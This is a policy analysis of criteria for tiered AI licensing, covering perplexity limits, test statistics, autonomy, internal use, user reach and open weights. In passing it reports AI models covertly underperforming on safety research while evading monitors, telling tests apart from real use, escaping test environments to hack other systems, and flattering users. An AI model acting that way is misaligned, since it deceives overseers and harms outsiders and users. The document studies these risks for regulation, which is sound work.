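Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and his co-authors give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

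Even honestly reported scores can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose one model answers nine out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly and assigns a probability of 99.9% to every answer it gives, including the wrong one. Another answers eight correctly and assigns 75% each time. The first model is more accurate but has the higher perplexity, about 2.0 compared with 1.7, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

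The third objection is that if a limit applied only to pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

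Besides loss, Kaplan would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. Larsen and his co-authors share several of these concerns but are more favourable to a perplexity limit. They worry most that researchers would keep finding better methods during a pause, so that a company could leap ahead once the limit was lifted or broken. They would still support the limit if an independent party judged compliance.

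Kaplan's summary suggests a more modest use of loss in licensing, because he writes that it tends to set "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is therefore a good reason to move a model into a higher tier, but regulators would have no reason to exempt a model because its loss is high. They could have used perplexity this way to catch some of the Claude models that fall below 10²⁶ operations, though o3 shows why they would still need to test the finished model.

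### How chance affects a test score

Suppose a law moves a model up a tier if it completes at least 80 out of 100 tasks. The model's true rate is the share it would complete if testers could give it an unlimited number of similar tasks. A test with 100 tasks is only a sample, and its result varies by luck. For a true rate of 80%, the standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is:

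√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

If the tasks are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a model will reach the trigger and be flagged.

| True rate | Chance of a flag, trigger at 80% | Chance of a flag, trigger at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.1% | 17% |
| 70% | 2% | 55% |
| 75% | 15% | 90% |
| 80% | 56% | 99% |
| 85% | 93% | Almost 100% |

A model with a true rate of 80% belongs in the higher tier, but it scores below the 80% trigger 44% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 70% reduces that to less than 1%, though the test then also flags about one in six models whose true rate is only 65%. These false alarms are acceptable if a flag leads to a second, longer test, but harder to justify if a flag stops a release for six months.

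Adding tasks makes both errors less likely. With 400 tasks, the standard error halves to 2 points. A trigger at 75% would then have less than a 1% chance of missing a model with a true success rate of 80%, and would almost never flag one with a rate of 65%. The tasks have to differ from each other, because 400 variations on one exercise give little more information than a few.

The rule also has to count every attempt. If a developer tested a model with a true success rate of 80% on three fresh sets of 100 tasks, it would have an 82% chance of getting at least one score below 80%, and it could submit only that score. Requiring the developer to register each test in advance, or to pool all the results, would prevent this.

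*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) criticises the EU AI Act and the main US risk framework for requiring safety without giving a number for acceptable risk. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The paper proposes that an authority first set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions of use. Engineers would then test random samples and calculate an upper limit for the true failure rate.

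Their worked example is a car's automatic braking system, and their method deals with random disturbances, so it would not show how a model behaves under deliberate attack. The division of labour is still useful for capability tests. Legislators or regulators can decide what success rate is dangerous and how often a test may miss it, and statisticians can then calculate the number of tasks and the trigger.

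### Why a low score may be misleading

A longer test doesn't help if the model performs below its ability throughout. Elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do, includes removing refusals, giving the model suitable tools and trying different instructions. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and complying in 5–20% of cases. If a model could complete 85% of the tasks but refused a tenth of those, it would score about 77% and fall below an 80% trigger. A user who found a way around the refusals could still get it to complete 85%.

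Outside testers often have less access than they need to find out what a model can do. The 2024 commentary *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the UK's AI Safety Institute had only shallow access when it tested that model, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. It also pointed out that users have much more time than evaluators and can use techniques invented after the test. A law that relies on outside tests should therefore give testers a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

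A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI listed this in 2025 as a subject for further research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. Although those tasks were not tests for dangerous capabilities, the finding means that a regulator can no longer assume a model is performing as well as it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which would let them behave differently in each.

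Testers can check for hidden ability by briefly training a copy of the model on tasks like those in the test. A large jump in performance after so little training suggests that the ability was already there. Larsen and his co-authors suggest a similar step for finding abilities that a company has deliberately concealed. The check requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, and it can fail if the ability is well hidden.

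Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating. Newer tests can stop being informative much faster. Scores on the capture-the-flag exercise that OpenAI used in 2025 rose from 27% to 76% in three months, and at that pace the exercise would have been nearly useless for ranking models within a year.

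Saturation is less of a problem when a test is used to trigger a higher tier than when it is used to rank models. If a test measures the dangerous ability well, every model that passes it belongs in the higher tier, even if that includes all the new ones. But if the test is easier than the dangerous task itself, then once every model passes, the regulator knows only that it can't rule the danger out. OpenAI was in roughly this position with Critical cyber capabilities. A statute that names a particular benchmark will probably be out of date before its first review, so a body that can change the tests quickly should choose them.

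### When a test result is enough

A regulator has to decide whether to grant a licence to train before there is a model to test. It can extrapolate from the developer's previous model. Epoch AI projects its index from past trends, and once pre-training is over, the model's loss gives a further indication of its capabilities. Testers can also repeat their tests during training. None of these methods would reliably have predicted the jump in capabilities from GPT-4o to o1, which came from reinforcement learning on a model with almost the same loss.

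A better default would be for the regulator to presume that a developer's next model belongs in at least the same tier as its last one, and to revise the tier if test results justify it. Axios reports that OpenAI took a similar approach in late 2025, planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach its High level in cybersecurity.

Capability tests are most reliable when the model succeeds. If a model completes 90 of 100 realistic hacking tasks, weak elicitation or sandbagging can't account for the result, though the developer might show that the answers had leaked into the training data. A regulator can reasonably move a model up a tier on such evidence, whatever its training compute.

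Moving a model to a lower tier, or leaving it below a threshold, requires a safety margin. If the danger level is a score of 80% on 100 tasks, two standard errors come to 8 points. If experience with similar models suggests that better elicitation would add another 10 points, the model should have to score below 62% to be exempt. The regulator should raise that 10-point estimate if the testers had only shallow access. A model that scores between 62% and 80% should stay in the higher tier until it is retested with more tasks and fuller access.

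## Assigning tiers by autonomy and internal use

Autonomy is the length and difficulty of the work a system completes without a person stepping in. Two models with the same knowledge can differ greatly in autonomy. If a model only answers questions about hacking, a person has to carry out the attack. A model that can break into a network, recover from its own mistakes and continue overnight can carry out the attack itself, and one operator can run many copies of it.

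### Ability and permission

A model's ability to work alone is separate from the freedom its developer gives it. Suppose two companies use the same coding model, which can handle a full day's work. At one company, an engineer approves every command before it runs. At the other, the model works overnight with access to the machines that train the next model. A mistake or a hidden goal could do far more damage at the second company.

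*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats how much an agent is permitted to do on its own as a design choice, and grades it by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
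| 4 | Approver | Signs off only on risky or pre-specified steps |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent |

An AI system's permissions are easier to observe than its abilities. Permissions depend on account settings, access rights and approval prompts, which leave records an auditor can read. Abilities have to be tested, and a weak test may miss them.

But permission is much easier to change after classification. An administrator can move an agent from level 4 to level 5 in a minute by switching off the approval prompt, whereas raising a model's ability usually takes more training or better tools. A regulator that put a model in a low tier because it ran at level 2 would have to rely on the developer not to change the settings. Setting the tier by ability and making the permission level a condition of the licence would be safer, because the developer would then have to notify the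 regulator before loosening it.

### Aguirre's tiers

Autonomy plays the largest part in the scheme in physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality (a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not trained for) and intelligence (expert-level skill). A system's tier depends on how many of the three are strong. Above the first two tiers, developers have duties before both training and deployment.

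| Tier | Condition | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level; independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk; also cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
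| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ training operations or 10²⁰ operations per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The RT-4 ban would last until countries agreed to lift the compute limits.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, published an earlier version with examples. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is in tier 1 because it is better than any human at one narrow task but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3 is also in tier 1 because it is general but unreliable. OpenAI's o3 is in tier 2 because it is both general and expert. This version sets stricter deployment duties at the top, where the developer would have to prove mathematically that the system meets its specifications.

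For a general model with expert skills, autonomy alone decides between tier 2 and tier 3. The institute's version counts a system as autonomous if it "is able to" carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant oversight. The version in Aguirre's essay also counts systems that "can easily be made to" do so. Under the institute's wording, a developer might release a model without the software that turns it into an agent and argue for tier 2, even if a customer could add that software in an afternoon. The essay's wording covers such a model, though it does not define "easily". A regulator could define it as, for example, achievable by one engineer in a week with public tools.

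Counting properties is easy to follow, but it gives all three the same weight, so a simple trading bot and an expert virology model would both be in tier 1. Aguirre recognises this problem and suggests that the virology model should probably go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive. The scheme also has no numerical test for "strong", so developers and regulators could disagree about borderline models. If most leading models became strong in all three properties, tier 3 would no longer separate them.

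Aguirre would use liability to put the burden of proof on developers. Those who built highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, but they could avoid this liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. A system would count as passive only if it stayed passive after modest modification. This makes developers produce evidence for a lower tier, but it does not help find developers who hide their work. Koopmanschap and Barten found that Aguirre's plan included licences and approval before training, but no measures to detect hidden data centres.

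### Measuring how long a model can work alone

The best-known measure of autonomous ability is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human times. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. The model may finish much faster or slower than a person would.

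One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)ᵏ)

The exponent k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found in early 2025 that models' 80% horizons were about a fifth of their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a k of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and on about 10% of tasks that take a person 130 hours.

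A company deciding what work to delegate to a model would look at its time horizon at 80% success. A regulator worried that the model could copy its own weights to an outside server should look at much lower success rates, because one success may be enough. A model with a 10-hour horizon could still cause harm on a task that takes two weeks.

METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about an hour in early 2025, and estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. Even a 6-hour horizon would imply a doubling time of less than five months between the two models. METR warned that the estimate was extremely noisy because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks.

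If a tier began at 40 hours, or one working week, this estimate would not show whether Claude Opus 4.6 belonged in it, because the central estimate is below 40 hours and the top of the interval is above it. More long tasks would narrow the range, but they are expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. The tasks also have clear instructions and mostly automatic marking, unlike much company work, so a model may manage less in a real office than its horizon suggests.

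A time horizon is therefore good enough to trigger a closer look, but not to decide on its own whether a developer needs permission to use a model. Like other test results, it also comes too late to help decide whether to license a training run.

### Use inside the developer

Developers run their strongest models in-house first, where staff may give them more freedom than any customer could, including access to the company's source code and training machines. A rule triggered by release doesn't cover this period, and it never applies to a model that stays in-house.

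Several groups want the law to cover the period before a model's release. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, Brennan Center, 2026) argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A model that escapes during a test can harm outsiders before its developer has decided whether to release it.

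*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has the widest wording. It defines "deployment" to include internal use, so every safety standard and government examination would apply to a covered model regardless of who was using it. A court could also extend an emergency order that stopped internal use.

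The FRONTIER Act is narrower. In the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, release triggers the public report on each new model, and separate clauses cover internal use. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, and the company must send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. A very large developer's outside assessor must also cover internal use and report at least twice a year.

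The EU AI Act is less clear about internal use. Its duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Act's explanatory text also exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same text, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

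Suppose a very large developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, uses it for a year to write code and run experiments, and never releases it.

| Rule | Treatment of the unreleased model |
|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | All standards and examinations apply from the first internal use |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | No public report; quarterly risk summaries and outside assessment apply |
| EU AI Act | Unclear: the research exclusion points one way, the sentence on systemic risk the other |

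The case would be clearer if the developer planned to sell the model in the EU, because the European Commission treats pre-training as the start of a model's life. The gap is widest for a model that stays in-house permanently.

ARI's wording is the best starting point for a licensing regime because it does not require a separate clause for each duty. But it would cover only models above 10²⁶ operations, from developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI accepts that more efficient training may let models below that threshold match today's frontier models, so a powerful model could run inside a company without being covered. ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

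The law would also have to distinguish internal use from testing, or developers could describe a year of ordinary work as an extended test. A workable rule might be that internal use begins when staff first rely on the model's output for anything other than evaluating that model. The regulator could check the start date against access logs.

### Automated AI research as a trigger

Internal use of AI to automate AI research may deserve its own trigger. If AI systems do most of the designing and training of their successors, a company's models could improve faster than a regulator can revise its tests. ARI gives two more reasons to treat this use separately. Reporting is easier to set up early, because people supervise less of the research as more of it is automated. Researchers also disagree about whether automation will lead to runaway progress or stall, and the evidence that could settle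 the question is held by companies with reasons to keep it private.

ARI would have developers file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of a material change, much as listed companies report to US financial regulators. The reports would include:

- the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each category of research;
- the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined;
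- the state of human oversight, including whether people can and do step in before an output enters the wider research, and whether they have the time and information to judge it;
- developers' own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work the AI replaced, as a supplement only.

These measures are easier to audit than a general claim that "AI wrote most of our code", but ARI has not set a threshold on any of them for moving a developer up a tier. It leaves the measurement rules to the regulator.

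The share of compute that counts as autonomous work depends on how the rules define that work. Suppose an agent uses 1% of a company's compute to design an experiment, and running the experiment uses another 30%. If a person approved the design, the company could report only the 1% as autonomous work. If the whole experiment counts because an agent designed it, the figure is 31%. Both definitions are defensible, but only the second would put the company over a 20% trigger.

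The share of outputs that people check can also mislead. If agents produce 10,000 pieces of work and 10 contain a serious hidden flaw, checking a random 5% has only about a 40% chance of including any of the 10. Checking 20% raises this to about 89%, but the reviewer still has to recognise the flaw. A reviewer with 2,400 code changes to approve in an eight-hour day has 12 seconds for each. ARI therefore asks about the volume and speed of the work as well as whether someone signed it off.

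The main objection is that there is no agreed measure of automated research. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, for example, depends on how its own researchers work, so another company could not simply adopt it. Developers might also choose whichever definition gave the lowest figure. ARI promises that no developer will be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone, but a developer whose high figure moved it into a tier with heavier duties might see that as a penalty.

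The SAFE AI draft does not rely on measuring the overall degree of automation. Hashim and colleagues interpret the power it grants to require a set level of human oversight as effectively a power to ban fully automated AI research. However, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

For now, the regulator would do better to collect the quarterly figures without attaching a tier to them, and to base the trigger on permissions. A developer could move up a tier if it let an AI system start a training run above a set size, change the code that monitors AI systems, or alter its own successor's training data without a named person's approval. An auditor can check each of these in access settings and logs. The regulator could add a numerical trigger once several companies had reported using the same definitions for long enough to show which figures were comparable.

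## Assigning tiers by how widely a model is used

The harm a released model can do depends partly on how many people and systems rely on it. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice once in every million conversations. At 100,000 conversations a month, that happens about once every ten months. At a billion conversations a month, the same model gives such advice about a thousand times a month.

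According to the EU AI Act's explanatory text, systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and its reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. The study focuses on bias. A chatbot that tended to argue against AI regulation might sway only a small share of its users, but if it had millions of users, it could shift public opinion. This kind of harm can occur without a malicious user or a frontier model. Röttger and colleagues think it is almost certainly happening already, but they don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

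Catastrophic misuse is different because one user may be enough to cause it, though the number of users still affects the odds. If one person in ten million would use a model to attempt a biological attack, a service with 60 million users would have about six such users on average, while a service with 100,000 would have about a 1% chance of having one. But someone who wants to make a weapon will look for the model that helps most, so a small user base gives less protection than this calculation suggests.

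The other weakness is that user numbers exist only after release. A rule that put little-used models in a low tier would therefore put every model there on its first day, including any dangerous ones.

### Existing and proposed thresholds

The Commission consults Annex XIII of the AI Act when it considers designating a model, and two of the criteria listed there measure reach. A draft US bill and the EU's Digital Services Act use different measures.

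| Rule | Who counts | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 | A presumption of high impact on the EU market, which the Commission weighs with other factors |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered end-users | None given | One more factor to weigh |
| Ball's draft bill | Individual US persons, as a monthly average over 12 months | 25 million | Publish a description of how the AI should behave |
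| Digital Services Act | Active users in the EU, as a monthly average over six months | 45 million | Risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers |

The 10,000-business threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because a bakery that uses a chatbot to write menus counts as much as a bank. The annex also refers to businesses to which a model "has been made available", so read literally, a model added to a large cloud company's catalogue could pass 10,000 before anyone had used it. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, uses the same number but counts only businesses that were active during the year. It also sets a threshold of more than 45 million monthly end users, according to EUbusiness.

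The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) uses reach mainly to protect consumers. Developers with at least 25 million users and products that minors might foreseeably use would have to publish a "Model Spec". It would set out how the AI should behave, which rules it may never break and what the developer does to protect minors. A developer of a language model designed mainly for children would have to publish one however few users it had. For catastrophic risk, the proposal uses spending instead, requiring developers to publish a safety framework once they have spent $1 billion on AI research in 36 months.

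### The Digital Services Act in practice

The Digital Services Act provides the best evidence of how a reach threshold works. Its threshold is 45 million users, a tenth of the EU's population, and the European Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. Online platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers every six months. The Commission had designated 28 services by the end of August 2026, according to its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

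ChatGPT's search feature passed the threshold during 2025. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the last comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Date | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | About 120 million |
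| Designation in August 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

In October 2025, a Commission spokesperson said that an assessment of the new numbers had begun (Euronews, 2025). The designation followed ten months later. The extra duties start in January 2027, about 15 months after the end of the first reporting period in which the average was above the threshold.

Designation can be faster. Shein, an online marketplace, reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the European Commission designated it two months later, according to the Commission's report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). ChatGPT was harder to classify because the law covers platforms and search engines, and a chatbot can answer with or without searching the web.

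This distinction also affects the count, because a search engine's active users are people who submit a query and see indexed information. Someone who only chats with the model is not counted. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the 159.1 million as "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. A licensing law that copied the threshold would need a new definition of an active user.

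In its 2025 report, the European Commission judged the threshold well calibrated, though it may reconsider the scope of the law in 2027 because of generative AI. The Commission was assessing its own rule and the social harms of platforms, so its conclusion gives little support for using 45 million as a threshold for AI models.

### Three definitions of a user

A website's tier can depend on how its users are defined. On the European Commission's list of designated services, the fashion retailer Zalando has 74.5 million monthly users for its whole shop but 26.8 million for goods from other sellers. Zalando challenged its designation in court and lost. Users of AI models are harder to count because much of the use happens inside other companies' products.

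Suppose that in a typical month, 8 million people use a developer's own chatbot and 60 million use the same model through other firms' products, such as a bank's help desk or a word processor. Three million people do both. Forty million software agents also call the model with no person taking part. The licensing regime's middle tier starts at 45 million users and its upper tier at 100 million.

| Definition of a user | Count | Tier |
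|---|---|---|
| A person who uses the developer's own service | 8 million | Lower |
| A person who uses the model directly or through another firm's product | 65 million | Middle |
| A person or software agent that uses the model | 105 million | Upper |

The first definition is the easiest to apply, because the developer has the records and an auditor can check them. But it misses 57 million of the 65 million people. Ball's draft may have the same problem, because it counts individuals who log in to the developer's AI system or call it through an application programming interface (API), which other software uses to reach a model. When a bank's customer types a question, the bank's software makes the call, so the customer might not count. The draft would let the Federal Trade Commission set the counting method, which could settle whether such customers count.

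Röttger and colleagues propose something close to the second definition. Every company that offers a model to users, whether or not it built the model, would report its monthly users once that number passed a threshold. A regulator would add up the reported users for each model. The bank would report its own customers, so the developer would not need to know about them. People who only read an AI-written article would not count, because otherwise the total could include every internet user.

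They expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and the threshold for the model itself to be in the millions. Since nobody has the data to set either number well, they suggest collecting reports for several months first. They reject public substitutes such as downloads, search volume and news coverage, which measure popularity rather than use.

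Adding up reports counts some people more than once. In the example, it gives 68 million instead of 65 million, and Röttger and colleagues expect the effect of double counting to be negligible. The effect would be much larger if the 60 million were itself the sum of reports from many products. If each person used three of those products on average, the 60 million would represent only 20 million people. The true total could then be no more than 28 million, which is in the lower tier.

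Companies could remove the duplicates by tracking people across products. But the European Commission staff's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) advises that the Digital Services Act neither requires nor permits tracking for this purpose. People know which products they use, so a survey could estimate the overlap instead. Röttger and colleagues oppose using surveys to count a model's users because people often do not know which model they are using, but correcting for overlap does not require them to know the model.

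Two other details could change a model's tier. Röttger and colleagues would require more than one request a month, so that people who try a model once do not count. If 25 million of the 65 million users made only one request that month, the total would drop to 40 million and the model would fall into the lower tier. They would also count each version of a model separately. A developer could then divide its 65 million users among five slightly different versions with 13 million each. Ball's draft avoids this by adding together "substantially similar offerings".

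The third definition has a more basic flaw. A firm could choose its own count by giving the same job either to one agent that makes a million calls or to a million agents that make one call each. The Digital Services Act lets companies discount bots they can identify, which is reasonable for measuring an audience. But ignoring automated use of an AI model altogether would be a mistake, because an agent that approves payments or orders medical supplies affects people who never interact with it.

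The second definition is therefore the best basis for a tier, as long as the regulator corrects for overlap and counts similar versions together. The regulator could separately collect figures on automated use, such as how many organisations run agents on the model and how many of the agents' actions take effect without a person's approval.

### Critical infrastructure

A model can also have few users and still be hard to do without. Suppose 200 engineers at an electricity company use a model to balance supply on a grid that serves 20 million people. The model has 200 users under the first two definitions, and the company counts as one business towards the 10,000 in Annex XIII.

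If the model failed and the engineers needed six hours to restore power without it, the public would lose 120 million person-hours of electricity. The 65 million users of the model in the earlier example would lose about 11 million person-hours of a much less important service if that model failed and each of them took ten minutes to switch to a competitor.

Röttger and colleagues recognise that a model may pose systemic risk in infrastructure, healthcare or finance, but they do not study this risk. A regulator could measure it by asking operators of critical services which models they depend on, how many people they serve and how long they could run without the model. Operators should report this because a developer often does not know how its customers use a model. A model could then move up a tier if, for example, services for more than 5 million people could not run for a day without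 it.

The reports would also show when many operators depend on the same model. If ten hospital groups all use one model, one faulty update could disrupt all of them at once. They would be unlikely to all lose their models on the same day if each group used a different one.

### Duties that suit reach

Reach is a sensible trigger for duties that start after release and become more useful as more people use a model. Incident reporting is a good example, because wide use generates enough reports to reveal rare faults. *The California Report* suggests requiring reports from developers and inviting them from users, starting with a narrow set of harms. Developers would have to do the work of reporting only when something went wrong. The main difficulty is under-reporting, which occurs even in mandatory systems such as those for vaccine reactions.

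Consumer protection rules also suit tiers based on how widely a model is used. Under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to minors, mental well-being and elections, whether or not ChatGPT runs on a frontier model. Where critical infrastructure relies on a model, a licence could require the developer to give notice before changing or withdrawing it, and the infrastructure's operator to practise working without it.

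Duties designed for dangerous capabilities are less suited to models placed in a tier because many people use them. Röttger and colleagues reviewed the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and found that its rules on red-teaming and protecting weights mainly address frontier capabilities. If a weak but popular model entered the systemic-risk tier because of its user numbers, its developer would have to guard the weights closely, even though a thief would gain little from them.

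Regulators cannot use a model's reach to decide who needs permission to train it, because a planned model has no users. An established developer could forecast how many it would have, since a new model often replaces an old one in the same products. OpenAI, for instance, could expect many ChatGPT users to use its next model. But that forecast would not show whether the training run was likely to produce a dangerous model. A start-up with no customers could plan an equally dangerous run and truthfully forecast very few users, and a company that planned to keep its model in-house would count only its own staff as users.

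## Whether open weights should raise or lower the tier

A regulator can count a model's users only if the companies that run it keep records. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can run private copies, and nobody knows how many people do so or what they use the model for. Some experts conclude that open models belong in a higher tier, while others want lighter rules because of the benefits of openness.

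### Five grades of access

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes openness as a range, from systems that a company reserves for internal use to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. Five grades of openness are enough for licensing.

| Grade | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Nothing | Everything |
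| Service | Send requests and get answers | Filters, monitoring, accounts, withdrawal |
| Fine-tuning service | Train their own version on the developer's machines | The same, though customers can change how the model behaves |
| Weights for vetted holders | Run and alter the model on their own machines | Who receives a copy, and on what terms |
| Weights for all | Run, alter and pass on the model | Nothing |

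Thinking Machines, which sells a fine-tuning service, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that such a service offers most of the benefits of openness. Misuse can be more serious than with an ordinary service, but the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes giving some powerful models only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank checks researchers before it shares health data. Researchers could also work in a sandbox, where they use the model without receiving the weights.

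Any vetted holder could leak the weights and so make them available to everyone. If each holder has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten holders and 87% with 200. A licence for this grade should therefore limit the number of holders and set security rules for each of them.

Developers often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights and kept the training data and code private. Whether the weights are published matters most for a licensing tier, and the terms of use matter much less. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese users used Meta's open models for military purposes, although Meta's terms prohibited it. A developer shouldn't get a lower tier for banning misuse it cannot detect.

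### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI published that August. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not take those copies back. A developer can publish a corrected version, but it reaches only the people who choose to install it.

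Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough time and data can undo an open model's safeguards, so developers can only increase how much time and data it takes. Developers also can't monitor or cut off copies on other people's computers, whereas a company that runs its model as a service can notice that a customer is preparing an attack and close the account.

### The case for a higher tier

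*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed argument for stricter treatment. They wrote it for the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights. They would judge a closed model as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring in place, and an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it. An open model would therefore cross a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

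Suppose 40 people a year try to use a model for a serious cyberattack. If the developer offers it only as a service, filters and account checks might stop 36 of them. If the weights are public, all 40 can go ahead with an unfiltered copy. The model is equally capable in both cases, but ten times as many people can use it for an attack.

Wrongly allowing a release is also harder to correct than wrongly blocking one, because a regulator can approve a blocked release six months later but can't recall weights that are already public. When many products rely on the same open model, they all share its flaws.

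Tse and colleagues accept one limit to this argument. Running and modifying the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so they think the added misuse risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. That protection seems weak and short-lived. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. People can also rent a large open model from a hosting company. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that one long hacking test would cost $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5. Opus did get further in the test.

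### The case for a lower tier

Open weights also improve safety in some ways, because outsiders can check a developer's claims and do safety research that would be impossible without the weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study open weights. Casper and colleagues write that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

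Open weights also benefit users. A hospital can keep patient records on site by running an open model there. AISI notes that the provider of an open model cannot change or withdraw the version a customer relies on. Small companies can build on an open model without paying for a large training run, and speakers of less common languages can adapt it themselves. Tse and colleagues argue that this spreads influence over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries.

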